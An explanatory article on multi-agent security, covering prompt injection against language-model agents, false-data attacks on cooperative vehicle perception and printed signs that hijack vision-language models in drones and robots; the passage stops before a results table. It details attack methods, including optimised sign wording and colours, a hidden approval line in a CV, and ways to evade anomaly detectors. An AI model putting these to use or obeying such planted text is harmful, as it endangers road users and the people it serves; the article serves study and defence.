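# Security risks of multi-agent systems across robots and vehicles, digital assistants and mixed reality

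## What a multi-agent system is and how it can be attacked

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another, by exchanging messages or acting in the same surroundings, together with the people and institutions involved. An agent here is a system that perceives, decides and acts for someone with some autonomy. It can be a program, such as an assistant that reads and answers email, or a machine, such as a car or a drone. Security researchers study how an attacker who controls one part of the system can do harm through the others, and how the parts can do harm together when nobody is attacking.

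Cars, software assistants and mixed-reality headsets can all act on information from other parties that they cannot easily check. A car may brake for a pedestrian outside the view of its own cameras because a vehicle further up the road has reported one by radio. If the report is false, braking could cause a rear-end collision. An assistant may move a meeting because an email says that the room has changed. A false email could waste ten minutes, or lose the user money if the assistant can also pay invoices. A headset that adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of a building may draw an arrow on the floor where a colleague's headset placed one. A false arrow could lead the wearer into a stairwell.

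The woman is her assistant's principal, which Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as the individual, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts. A driverless taxi's principal is presumably the company that runs it, and the pedestrian in front of the taxi has no say over it. Hammond and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they note that the line between an AI agent and other AI systems is not always clear. This line matters less for security than it might seem, because a false reading from a roadside sensor can make a car brake even though the sensor is hardly an agent.

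### From a workshop to a field

Mostly separate groups of researchers have studied the security of cars, digital assistants and headsets. A workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, held in New Orleans on 16 December 2023, treated them as one subject. Mehta (2023) announced it as the first of its kind in the call for papers, *Multi-Agent Security Workshop*, and the official programme, NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Security*, is subtitled "Security as Key to AI Safety". The organisers complained on the workshop's website that people working on cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to share what they knew.

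The MASEC workshop (2023) described multi-agent systems ranging from autonomous driving to digital assistants and mixed reality (displays that add virtual content to the physical surroundings or replace them). It counted humans, institutions, the underlying platforms and the "rules of engagement" as parts of the system. It applied the word "security" not only to data but also to a person's freedom from threats and coercion, and to the security of companies and nations.

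Counting rules as parts of the system is useful because a rule can create a weakness. Suppose that every car on a road must pull over when it receives an emergency message. An attacker who can send such a message can stop traffic without breaking into any car. The body that wrote the rule can remove that power by changing the rule, without modifying the cars.

In a keynote at the workshop, Hammond (2023) announced the report on multi-agent risks that he and his colleagues published in February 2025, which includes multi-agent security as one of its seven risk factors. Also in 2025, Schroeder de Witt (2025), one of the workshop's organisers, set out multi-agent security as a research field in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which had a much longer revision in April 2026. The paper defines the field as the study of threats that emerge or grow through AI agents' interactions, whether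 direct or through a shared environment. The definition also covers defences and governance, the design of safe protocols, the loss of performance and coordination caused by security measures, and agents' interactions with people and institutions.

Schroeder de Witt gives two reasons why multi-agent security needs its own field. First, conventional security relies on rigid protocols and access controls, whereas agents built on language models talk to each other in free-form text. Cryptographers have long known how parties who distrust one another can compute a result together, but nobody yet knows how much overhead such guarantees add when the parties converse in natural language. Second, parts that are each secure can form an insecure whole. He notes that most of the surveys that appeared after the first version of his paper still organise the threats around the single agent.

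His definition of a multi-agent system is narrower than the workshop's in one respect. It requires a network of at least two autonomous AI agents and gives people only a peripheral role, while the workshop counts them as part of the system. The workshop's definition fits the headset example better, because the component that acts on the false arrow is the woman wearing the headset.

### What there is to protect, and from whom

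A system can only be judged secure against a particular adversary. A threat model therefore specifies what needs protecting, who the adversary is, and what that adversary knows and can do. In the car example, the aim might be to protect the car's picture of the road from an adversary who owns another car on the same radio network. This adversary holds valid credentials for that one car and can change whatever it transmits, but nothing that other cars transmit. If the adversary has five cars instead of one, a defence that relies on a majority vote among nearby vehicles may fail. Schroeder de Witt points out that security engineers usually assume the worst case, in which a single powerful adversary directs all the compromised members. His list of possible adversaries includes states, criminal organisations, corporate competitors, security researchers, and agents that misbehave without anyone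 intending it.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Examples include the car's radio receiver, the assistant's inbox and the headset's link to the map it shares with other headsets. According to the security blog Shostack + Friends, Howard and LeBlanc's handbook *Writing Secure Code* does not mention trust boundaries in its 2002 edition but defines them in its 2003 edition. For a single program, an engineer can often treat everything inside as trusted and guard the few points where data or commands enter. In a multi-agent system, each agent is an outside party to every other agent, so the number of points to guard grows with the number of connections.

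Security engineers traditionally name three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can see information. An assistant that forwards its principal's medical letters to a stranger violates it. Integrity means that nobody can alter or corrupt data unnoticed. An attacker violates it by inserting a nonexistent pedestrian into a car's model of the road. Availability means that the system works when its legitimate users need it. An attacker who fills a headset's display with clutter violates it, even if no secret leaks.

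These goals were developed for stored and transmitted data. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) stresses that in a machine that moves, a corrupted observation can cause physical harm and not only a digital error. In mixed reality, a manipulated overlay could lead the wearer into harm by hiding a real danger or giving a false direction. The goals can also conflict. A car that stops at every doubtful message protects the integrity of its information but reduces its availability, and stopping in a fast lane is not clearly safer than driving on.

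### Prompt injection

Many newer agents run on a language model, a system that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should come next. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model receives text or other input as data but follows it as an instruction. Earlier software had a milder form of this weakness.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter's software instructs a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements, and then appends the CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him. If the model complies, it treats the candidate's data as a command, although he never had access to the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the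 attacker only has to leave the text somewhere the model will read it.

Confusing data with commands is an old problem in software. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a query into a web form, and careless software pastes it into the real query and runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by fixing the structure of the query first, then inserting the user's input only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not carry over to language models. SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix is coming, and he doubts that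 one ever will.

Developers use special markers to label which parts of a model's input come from the developer, the user, or an outside source such as a web page. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they don't create a hard security boundary. All the text still enters the model as one sequence, and the model has to learn to treat each part according to its label.

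Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activations to see how well models learn to distinguish the sources of their text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers: developer's instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer, and output from an outside tool. Then they trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the activations alone. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. Next they ran it on an actual conversation with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning when correctly marked, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as the user's words. The markers made almost no difference to the score,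 which depended instead on how the text sounded.

This seems to matter in attacks as well. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. A correlation of that kind does not settle the cause, but in a separate test Ye and colleagues had another model reword the injected passages, so that the argument stayed and the imitated style went, and success fell from 61% to 10%. (That test covered one particular kind of injection. How much of the ordinary kind comes down to style is less certain.)

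*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reported on nine leading models of the time, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that was both reliable and useful. Models have become far more resistant to attacks since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

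The half-percent rate is per attempt, and an attacker who can send one email can usually send more. If attempts succeeded independently, about 140 of them would give an even chance of at least one success against the most resistant model in the contest. Attempts are not quite independent, because attackers learn and some approaches never work. The models tested have since been replaced by their makers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026.

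The practical advice has therefore moved from prevention towards limiting the damage. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged party can trick into misusing its privileges. He endorses a rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a related rule from Meta. Without human approval, an agent should have at most two of three capabilities at once, namely access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. This is sensible but restrictive, because an assistant that handles email needs all three to be of much use.

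### A genuine sender and a false message

A system can reject messages from unknown senders, but neither authentication nor access control checks whether a message is true. In Schroeder de Witt's account, authentication verifies a party's identity with credentials, cryptographic signatures or certificates, and access control then determines what that party may do.

A valid signature on the radio report of the pedestrian shows that the holder of a certain key sent the report and that nobody altered it on the way. The holder may still be lying, or the holder's camera may have mistaken a poster for a person. Somebody may also have taken over the software that signs the reports, in which case the signature is genuine and the owner is honest, but the pedestrian does not exist. Prompt injection makes this last situation easy to bring about, because an assistant that has followed an instruction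 hidden in a web page still sends its next message under its own identity.

Software from a familiar sender isn't necessarily safe. Researchers found a malicious connector, a type of software that lets AI assistants reach outside tools and data, called postmark-mcp. Help Net Security reports that its publisher had released fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that sent data out. Checking the publisher's identity would not have caught the malicious version.

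Agents are harder to identify reliably than people. Most organisations currently let their agents use the credentials of a human employee or a service account, so when a task passes through several agents, investigators may be unable to tell which one acted. Showing people where content came from does not always help either, because users often misread that information, as Schroeder de Witt notes. Evidence that a message is true has to come from outside the message, such as from the car's own cameras, a second vehicle with a different view, or a telephone call to whoever booked the room.

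### Four questions for each case

Incidents in multi-agent systems involve many participants and often have no obvious culprit, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each incident. What did the attacker have to control? What carried the effect from one party to the next? What harm followed? Who could have stopped it?

In the postmark-mcp attack, the attacker controlled one published package and none of the victims' machines. The attacker's change reached users through routine updates. The harm was a loss of confidentiality. The developers who installed the new version could have stopped the attack by reading the changes, and anyone could have stopped it by denying the connector either private data or a way to send data out.

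Who could have prevented a harm depends largely on where the intent came from. Schroeder de Witt distinguishes harm that a human ordered, harm that arose from what an agent had learned, and mixtures in which a person set a broad goal and the agent chose the means. The damage may look the same in all three cases, but the first calls for tighter user access, the second for a different training objective, and the third for limits on what people may delegate.

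A multi-agent system can also fail without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues built a driving simulation in which one language model had learned the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another had learned an Indian convention of pulling left. A third model described the scene to both. Models without this special training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The models were already old in 2025 and no real car took part, so the failure rates are weak evidence about real traffic. But the mechanism does not depend on weak models, since each driver correctly followed the rule it had learned. Neither developer could have found the fault by testing its own model alone, but whoever put the two on the same road could have found it by testing them together.

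## Connected cars that share false detections

A self-driving car cannot see a pedestrian standing behind a parked lorry. Lidar, the laser scanner that many such cars use to measure distances around them, does not penetrate solid objects, and it returns only a few points from anything far away. A car coming from the other direction may have a clear view of her. If it transmits its sensor data, the first car can slow down before she steps into the road. In cooperative (or collaborative) perception, vehicles or robots combine their sensor data in this way to see what one alone cannot.

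A car benefits most from another car's report when it can't see the area itself, but then it also can't check the report. An attacker who owns one legitimate car on the network can try to exploit this by sending false detections. How hard this is depends on what data the cars send each other.

### Raw data, features or finished lists

In early fusion, cars exchange raw sensor data, usually lidar point clouds. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, put one lidar frame at about 4 megabytes. At ten frames a second, each car would have to send 320 megabits per second, which is too much for several cars to send at once over a typical 20 MHz vehicle radio channel. The attacker can add, move or delete points in its own cloud, but the result still has to look like a scan, with a plausible density of points, laser beams at the right angles, and nothing visible behind a solid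 object.

In intermediate fusion, each car's object-detection network converts its lidar points into a feature map, a grid over the road in which every cell holds a set of numbers summarising what the sensor found there. The car sends this grid to other cars, whose networks merge it with their own and then detect objects. Most current research uses this form because it needs less bandwidth than sharing raw data and detects objects more accurately than sharing lists of detected objects. An attacker can change any number in its own grid. Nobody can read a car or a pedestrian directly from these numbers, so a forged grid has to meet few constraints beyond keeping its values in their normal range. But the forged values must still outweigh those in the unaltered grids when the receiving network merges them.

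In late fusion, each car detects objects by itself and sends a very small message listing each object's position and size. An attacker can invent a pedestrian by adding one entry to the list.

### How one car inserts or erases another

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, is the field's usual starting point. Tu and colleagues had already shown that one dishonest car could ruin another's detections. Their attack was easy to notice because it added about 56 false objects to each frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. It also required data that no attacker could have obtained in time. Zhang and colleagues wanted to add or remove a single object at a location the attacker chose.

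The attacker in this threat model physically controls one participating car and can alter its sensors, its software and everything it transmits. The attacker also knows the detection model, because a working copy is installed in the car. The attacker cannot break the encryption or take over other cars, and at least some of the other cars are honest.

The attacker's main constraint is time. A lidar completes a scan about every 100 milliseconds, and the cars' scans are not synchronized. The forged data must arrive before the victim merges that round of scans, so the attacker cannot wait to see what the victim and the honest cars send in the same round. Zhang and colleagues solve this by preparing each forgery one round early. The attacker computes a forgery from the previous round's data, shifts it to where the target should be now, and sends it with its own new scan. This leaves a full cycle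 for the computation. For the slower of the two attacks, the computation took 89 milliseconds on average when run on the kind of computer that fits in a car.

To insert a car into raw data, the attacker's software places a three-dimensional model of a car at the chosen spot and calculates where the lidar's beams would have hit it. Erasing a car is harder because the other cars still send points from its surface. When the researchers replaced the target's points with bare ground, they succeeded in 5% of cases. It worked better to cover the real car with points from an odd shape, optimised beforehand so that the detector would not recognise it as a vehicle. For feature maps, the attacker starts with a similar forgery, then adjusts the map's numbers in the direction that most raises or lowers the detector's confidence at that spot.

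Zhang and colleagues tested insertion and erasure in 300 simulated scenarios each, with three to five cooperating cars and a target within 30 metres of the victim. The last two columns give the share of attacks that their own defence detected.

| What the cars share | False car inserted | Real car erased | Insertions detected | Erasures detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 81.2% |
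| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% | 80.8% | not tested |

The test for success was lenient, since an insertion counted if the victim detected anything that overlapped the target spot at all, and the average overlap was only about half. But the attack tolerated realistic faults quite well, still succeeding at least 60% of the time when one message in ten was lost at random.

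The results for object lists come from the merging rule. The victim accepts an object if any car reports it, so a single attacker can add a fake car but can't hide a real one that another car reports. A manufacturer could instead require reports from two cars. A lone attacker could then no longer add fake objects, but the victim would also ignore a real pedestrian whom only one car had detected.

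The tests with real vehicles took place at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. The researchers drove three cars with lidar and vehicle radios through eight scenarios, then ran the attacks on the recorded data, using Baidu's Apollo driving software as the victim. In one scenario, the victim is turning right on a green light while the attacker waits on another road. The attack on raw data made a moving car appear to cross the victim's path in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped for it. In another, the victim is pulling out of a parking space as a car approaches from behind. The attack hid that car for the first 45 frames. It failed for the last five, but by then it was too late to avoid the car, and Apollo reported a collision. The collision happened only in emulation, though the sensor data and driving software were real.

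### Comparing occupied and free space

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), relies on lidar's ability to detect empty space as well as objects. If a beam reaches the ground 30 metres away, nothing was standing in its path. Each car therefore maps the space around it as occupied, free or unknown, and sends the map, which takes up about 10 kilobytes, to the other cars. Anything hidden or more than 50 metres away counts as unknown.

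The receiving car first compares the maps. If one car has marked a spot as occupied and another has marked it as free, at least one of them is faulty or sending false data. The receiving car then merges the maps, treats disputed areas as unknown unless it can see them itself, and compares the result with the objects it has detected. An object in free space has probably been inserted. If a patch of road is occupied but has no detected object, somebody may have erased one. The process takes about 92 milliseconds.

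According to the abstract, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 3%. The detection rates for individual attacks are lower, between 81% and 84%, possibly because they are shares of all attempts, including failed ones. In the Mcity scenarios, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking.

A false-alarm rate of 3% may not be low for a check that runs ten times a second. If the rate applied to each frame independently, there would be a false alarm about every three seconds. Most false alarms concern places more than 60 metres from any honest car, so a driving system could probably ignore many of them. Pedestrians are a more serious problem. The false-alarm rate was around 12 percentage points higher for them than for cars, because they are small and slight errors in the maps can look like contradictions.

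An attacker who knows about CAD will also forge the map it shares. It can mark the invented car's position as occupied so that the map matches the false detection, but this does not change what the honest cars have mapped. It can also dispute large areas to make the merged map useless. The victim then relies on its own view, and in the simulations the detection rate for insertions fell from about 80% to about 70%. CAD fails completely only if no honest car can see the targeted spot.

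### Two honest cars at a junction

For example, car A is driving east along a main street, and car B is coming towards it from the east. Coordinates are in metres from A's position, with x running east and y running north, so B is at (50, 0). A side street 10 metres wide leads north between two buildings whose corners are at (20, 5) and (30, 5). The attacker is parked in the side street and can see all of it.

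The near corner limits A's view into the side street. The line from (0, 0) through (20, 5) rises one metre for every four metres along x, so A can see a point in the side street only if y ≤ x/4. Likewise, B, looking past the other corner, can see it only if y ≤ (50 − x)/4.

Suppose the attacker reports a pedestrian at (21, 6), just around the corner from A. A can see only up to y = 5.25 there, so it has no view of the spot. B can see up to y = 7.25, and its map marks the spot as free. B's map contradicts the attacker's report, so A detects that something is wrong.

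Now suppose that the attacker reports a car at (25, 30), coming down the side street at 10 metres per second. At x = 25, A and B can see only up to y = 6.25, so both their maps mark the reported position as unknown and the report contradicts neither. If A is also travelling at 10 metres per second and keeps its speed, it will see far enough up the side street after about 1.7 seconds to tell that the report is false. But because a car seems to be approaching the junction, A may brake hard before then, in front of any vehicle behind it.

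Even in the first case, A cannot tell from the contradiction which car is lying. If there really is a pedestrian at (21, 6), a dishonest B could mark the spot as free, and A would receive the same two reports. A third car with a view of the corner could show which report is true, unless it also belongs to the attacker. Braking gently in both cases is the cautious choice, but it lets the attacker slow A down at any time.

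In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres. With three to five cooperating cars close together, an attacker would rarely find a useful blind spot. But on a road where one car in fifty has the equipment, the victim might have no other equipped car nearby whose map it could check.

### What a certificate establishes

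Connected vehicles sign their messages under standards such as IEEE 1609.2. A recognised authority issues each sender a certificate confirming that the signing key belongs to an enrolled vehicle or roadside unit, and that the unit may send messages of a given kind. A valid signature therefore points to an enrolled unit, so receivers can reject messages from a stranger with a laptop and a radio transmitter.

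Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list the network standards among the defences that have no effect on their attacks, because their attacker falsifies the data before the car signs them. Certificates also do not reliably show how many cars are reporting an object. To prevent tracking, certificate schemes usually issue each car with several certificates that do not reveal its identity. If a tampered car can use more than one at a time, it can pose as several cars that agree with each other.

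The authority can revoke a car's certificates once somebody has shown that it sent false data, which protects later victims but not the first. Vehicle cybersecurity rules can make a car harder to take over, although an owner with tools and time is still hard to stop. Another proposal is to run the perception software in a protected part of the processor that can prove to other cars which program produced the data. Zhang and colleagues consider this hard to deploy and open to attacks that exploit side effects of the computation. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) add in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that the proof would take too long for real-time driving. Protecting the software would also do little to stop an owner who feeds false readings into the sensors.

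The receiving car's manufacturer is in the best position to prevent harm because it decides how much a report from a single unknown sender can change the car's behaviour.

### Attackers who know the defence

CAD's maps show each car which areas the others can see, so an attacker can also use them to find areas that no car can see. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, trained a network to find these areas from the last few rounds of maps and predict where they will be two frames later. The attacker then places its false object there. In simulation, CAD stopped 83.5% of insertions made with Zhang and colleagues' method, but only 32.0% of those made with the new one. For erasures the rate fell less, from 90.1% to 78.2%, presumably because the attacker cannot choose where a real car is, and some other car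 can usually see it.

Withholding the maps would not solve the problem, because Tao and colleagues' attacker estimates them from the feature maps when the defence shares none. Three such defences stopped fewer than a quarter of the targeted attacks, whichever method the attacker used.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao found an attack that works even when honest cars can see the targeted car. The attacker makes a real car appear up to half a metre from its true position, without inventing or erasing any cars. CAD ignores contradictions smaller than about 2.7 square metres, because honest maps never agree perfectly. An invented car takes up about 10 square metres, but a four-metre-long car shifted half a metre sideways covers only about 2 square metres of road it did not already cover, which is below the threshold.

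A half-metre shift is harmless in one frame, but over several frames the victim's software interprets the shifts as movement. It predicts that the car in the next lane will keep drifting towards the victim, and brakes for a lane change that is not happening. The attacker can also make an obstacle seem to be clear of the lane.

The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two cooperating cars, one of which was the attacker. The victim braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs, losing about half its speed within a second on average. In tests with a real obstacle, it braked late in 4 of 10 runs. When the researchers ran the attacks on simulated traffic data, CAD detected 5% to 13% of them, and two other defences detected at most 9%.

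The attack worked less often on traffic recorded by real vehicles, where it brought the predicted path of the other car within 3 metres of the victim in 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 19% to 50% on simulated traffic. It also needs a suitable car close to the victim, and the researchers tested it on academic software, not on any manufacturer's system.

The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, checks only objects that could affect the car's planned path. When the merged data and the car's own sensors disagree about such an object, PoseGuard compares the cars' features in the small area around it. Limiting the comparison to that area makes it easier to detect a forgery that changes only a few hundred of the grid's 140,000 cells. PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated traffic, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about half of those on the real recordings.

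PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker has to amplify its forged features to outweigh the honest ones. Without amplification, the attack is somewhat less reliable but much harder to catch. In single-frame tests on simulated data, this quieter forgery still moved the car to roughly the intended place in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected 9% to 15%. Zhang, Zhang and Mao fairly describe the result as a trade-off for the attacker, but these numbers make the quieter forgery an attractive option. They did not report whether it also leads to dangerous driving.

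### Outweighing the honest cars

Wang and colleagues show that whether adding more honest cars reduces the effect of false data depends on how the receiving car merges the data. Many current systems use attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight each car's features get at each location. It is meant to favour the car with the best view. Wang and colleagues' attack, SOMBRA, shapes the forged features so that they get more of this weight.

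In simulation SOMBRA erased a chosen object in 78% to 99% of cases, depending on which of four systems the victim used. It needed no contact with any car except the victim. The researchers also simulated a traffic jam with 50 cooperating cars, where a single attacker made at least 99% of all objects disappear from the victim's view in three of the systems and 71% in the fourth. (One of the three already missed 40% of the objects without any attack, so crowding alone had done part of the damage.)

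Wang and colleagues propose a defence called LUCIA, which compares each car's features with those of the others and gives less weight to a car that stands out. Its main reported success rate against targeted erasure is about 95%, but the rate was between 53% and 72% on three of the systems when the victim car could not see the target with its own sensors. People want cooperative perception mainly for such cases, for example when a pedestrian is behind a lorry. The rate may be lower partly because an honest car with a unique view also stands out. Wang and colleagues state that LUCIA still works more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapt to it. It did not help against the half-metre shifts that Zhang, Zhang and Mao developed later, which lowered the attacker's average trust score only from 0.509 to 0.494.

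In the attacks that researchers have tried, several attackers working together do only a little better than one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a second attacker raised the success rate by 2 to 5 percentage points and lowered CAD's detection rate by about 5 points. Zhang, Zhang and Mao measured how closely the victim's detection matched the attacker's intended position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The match improved from 0.53 with one attacker to 0.62 with two and 0.64 with three. A single attacker can already dominate the merging, so others add little. Extra attackers would be more useful against a defence that counts votes, because they could support the false detection, as in the junction example.

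Newer defences allow for this possibility. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, which merges data from random subsets of the other cars and looks for a subset whose results agree with what the car's own sensors detect. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) allows for any number of compromised cars and an attacker who knows the whole system. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) goes further and assumes the attacker may control all but one of the cars, possibly including the one that receives the data. This condition is much harsher than those usually allowed in classical work on Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how many members of a group can lie in arbitrary ways before the group fails.

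An attacker can also do harm by delaying the victim's software, without falsifying anything in particular. Wang, Song and colleagues (*CP-FREEZER*, 2025) designed messages that take the software as long as possible to process. Even a correct picture of the road is of little use if it arrives after the car should have braked. Checks on whether the detections are true might not detect such an attack, and each additional check uses some of the same 100 milliseconds.

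### How close this is to the road

Cooperative perception has been moving towards deployment. The standards body 3GPP specified a cellular radio link for vehicles in 2017. By 2023, according to Zhang and colleagues, there had been road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan, and Ford and Baidu had built datasets from real roads. Simpler connected vehicles, however, broadcast only their own position and movement, not what they perceive. An attacker who controls one can lie about where it is but cannot remove a pedestrian from what other cars detect.

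The published attacks ran in simulators or on recorded data, including recordings from Mcity, a closed test site. In May 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Mao were still working with open-source academic systems, and they note that industrial systems may have unpublished defences. None of these papers reports an attack on a public road. The risk therefore lies mostly in the future, when cars begin to brake or steer based on what strangers' cars have detected.

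The kind of data that cars share will affect which harm comes first. Academic attacks concentrate on feature maps, which cars can share only if they run compatible neural networks. Europe's standard format, the collective perception message, instead carries a list of detected objects that any manufacturer can read. Attacks on these lists have been studied less, but *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) presents a simulator that runs 76 kinds of attack on the European message formats and follows each one through to the vehicle's reaction and any collision. If the first cars on the market share lists and act on every entry, it will be easy for an attacker to make them brake for nothing and hard to hide a real pedestrian from them. A manufacturer could limit that harm by having the car slow down gently for an object that only one other vehicle has reported, and brake hard only when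 its own sensors or a second vehicle confirm it.

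## Text taken as an order: a printed sign and a calendar invitation

The attacks on cooperative perception all require a tampered car with valid credentials. If a machine's planning software can read text, an attacker may need only a printed sign. Some experimental cars, drones and robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. The model takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. It can interpret things no engineer foresaw, such as a handwritten notice that a bridge is closed. But it may also follow a notice put up by an attacker, which is prompt injection through the camera. Assistants that read their principal's email and calendar have the same weakness, and an attacker can reach them from anywhere.

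### Choosing the words and the colours

In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a method for designing signs that change what such a machine does. They assume the attacker cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software, but can place text where its cameras will see it, for example on a roof the attacker owns. They also assume the attacker knows the vehicle's task and its model's standing instructions, and can practise on the same model beforehand. If the vehicle runs a commercial model, anyone can pay to practise on it. The standing instructions are harder to get, though Burbano and colleagues point out that product documentation often discloses them.

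An obvious command often fails. The researchers took a picture of pedestrians crossing the road and added a sign telling a driving agent to go ahead, but the agent still chose to stop. When they changed the sign's colours and kept the same word, it chose to proceed. CHAI therefore searches in two stages for a combination of wording and appearance that works.

In the first stage, a second language model writes candidate phrases. It receives a description of the task and the vehicle, the target model's instructions, the result the attacker wants and a word limit. The attacker's software pastes each phrase in high-contrast colours onto several pictures of the scene and sends them to the target model. The phrase's score is the share of pictures for which the target gives the answer the attacker wants. The writing model then receives all the phrases so far with their scores and proposes another.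 The researchers limited the list to ten phrases.

In the second stage, the software chooses the phrase, the colour of the letters and usually the colour of the background together. It looks for the sign π that maximises

Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ],

where g pastes the sign into picture Iᵢ, f is the target model's answer given its instructions p, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 when the attack works on that picture and 0 when it doesn't. With ten phrases and about 17 million possible values for each of the two colours, there are far too many signs to try them all. The software uses the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing signs evenly from the whole range. It tests them, keeps the best and makes similar signs more likely in the next draw. After several rounds, most of the draws come from the part of the range where signs work.

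The sum over several pictures matters because the attacker doesn't know exactly where the camera will be. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, signs designed for one picture each worked on 84% of those pictures but only 48% of new ones. A sign designed for many pictures worked on 73% of those pictures and 71% of new ones.

The wording mattered more than the colours. In the same task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6% of the time, while well-chosen words in plain colours worked 26%.

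### Simulated drones, street photographs and a small robot car

The researchers tested CHAI on three tasks. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded roof. The second uses DriveLM, a research system that prompts a model with a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses a driving action. In the third, a drone running a tracking program called CloudTrack searches for a police car, and the attacker puts lettering on a civilian car. The images for both drone tasks came from a simulator. For DriveLM, the researchers digitally added the sign to photographs of real streets.

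The tests used GPT-4o and a smaller open-weight model, InternVL2.5 8B. The table gives results on pictures that the attack had not used during its search. The columns for pictures without a sign show how often the model made the attacker's choice by mistake.

| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on the crowded roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
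| A chosen driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Civilian car taken for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL looks more resistant, but partly it was just worse at the tasks. On the driving pictures, it already made the attacker's choice a third of the time, so the sign itself accounts for only about 18 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives a top success rate of 95.5% for the tracking task, whereas its tables go no higher than 92.5%.)

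The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's view kept changing as it flew. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. A sign declaring the other, debris-strewn roof safe diverted it in 92% of runs.

For the hardware test, the researchers printed the signs and placed them in front of a small robot car. A second robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other robot, and 93% with a sign beside it. The figures for InternVL were 17%, 54% and 42%. The paper defines a successful attack as a collision but describes the evaluation as a series of photographs taken in different positions and light, so the percentages seem to measure wrong commands rather than crashes.

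GPT-4o's explanations show that it had recognized the danger. One mentioned the robot ahead and a possible collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, so a bystander who couldn't read the sign might not notice the attack.

### Plain notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used unoptimised notes that anybody could write. At the Singapore University of Technology and Design, they set up a robot arm and an overhead camera at a table with three coloured baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables. They asked three vision-language models to put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note just below the baskets carried either a harmless greeting or one of twenty attacks.

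Three arrangements of the table, three versions of the command, and ten repetitions for each model brought the total to 5,670 trials. In each trial, the models received photographs and returned plans, and the arm did not move.

The greeting never caused an error. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over the three versions of the command.

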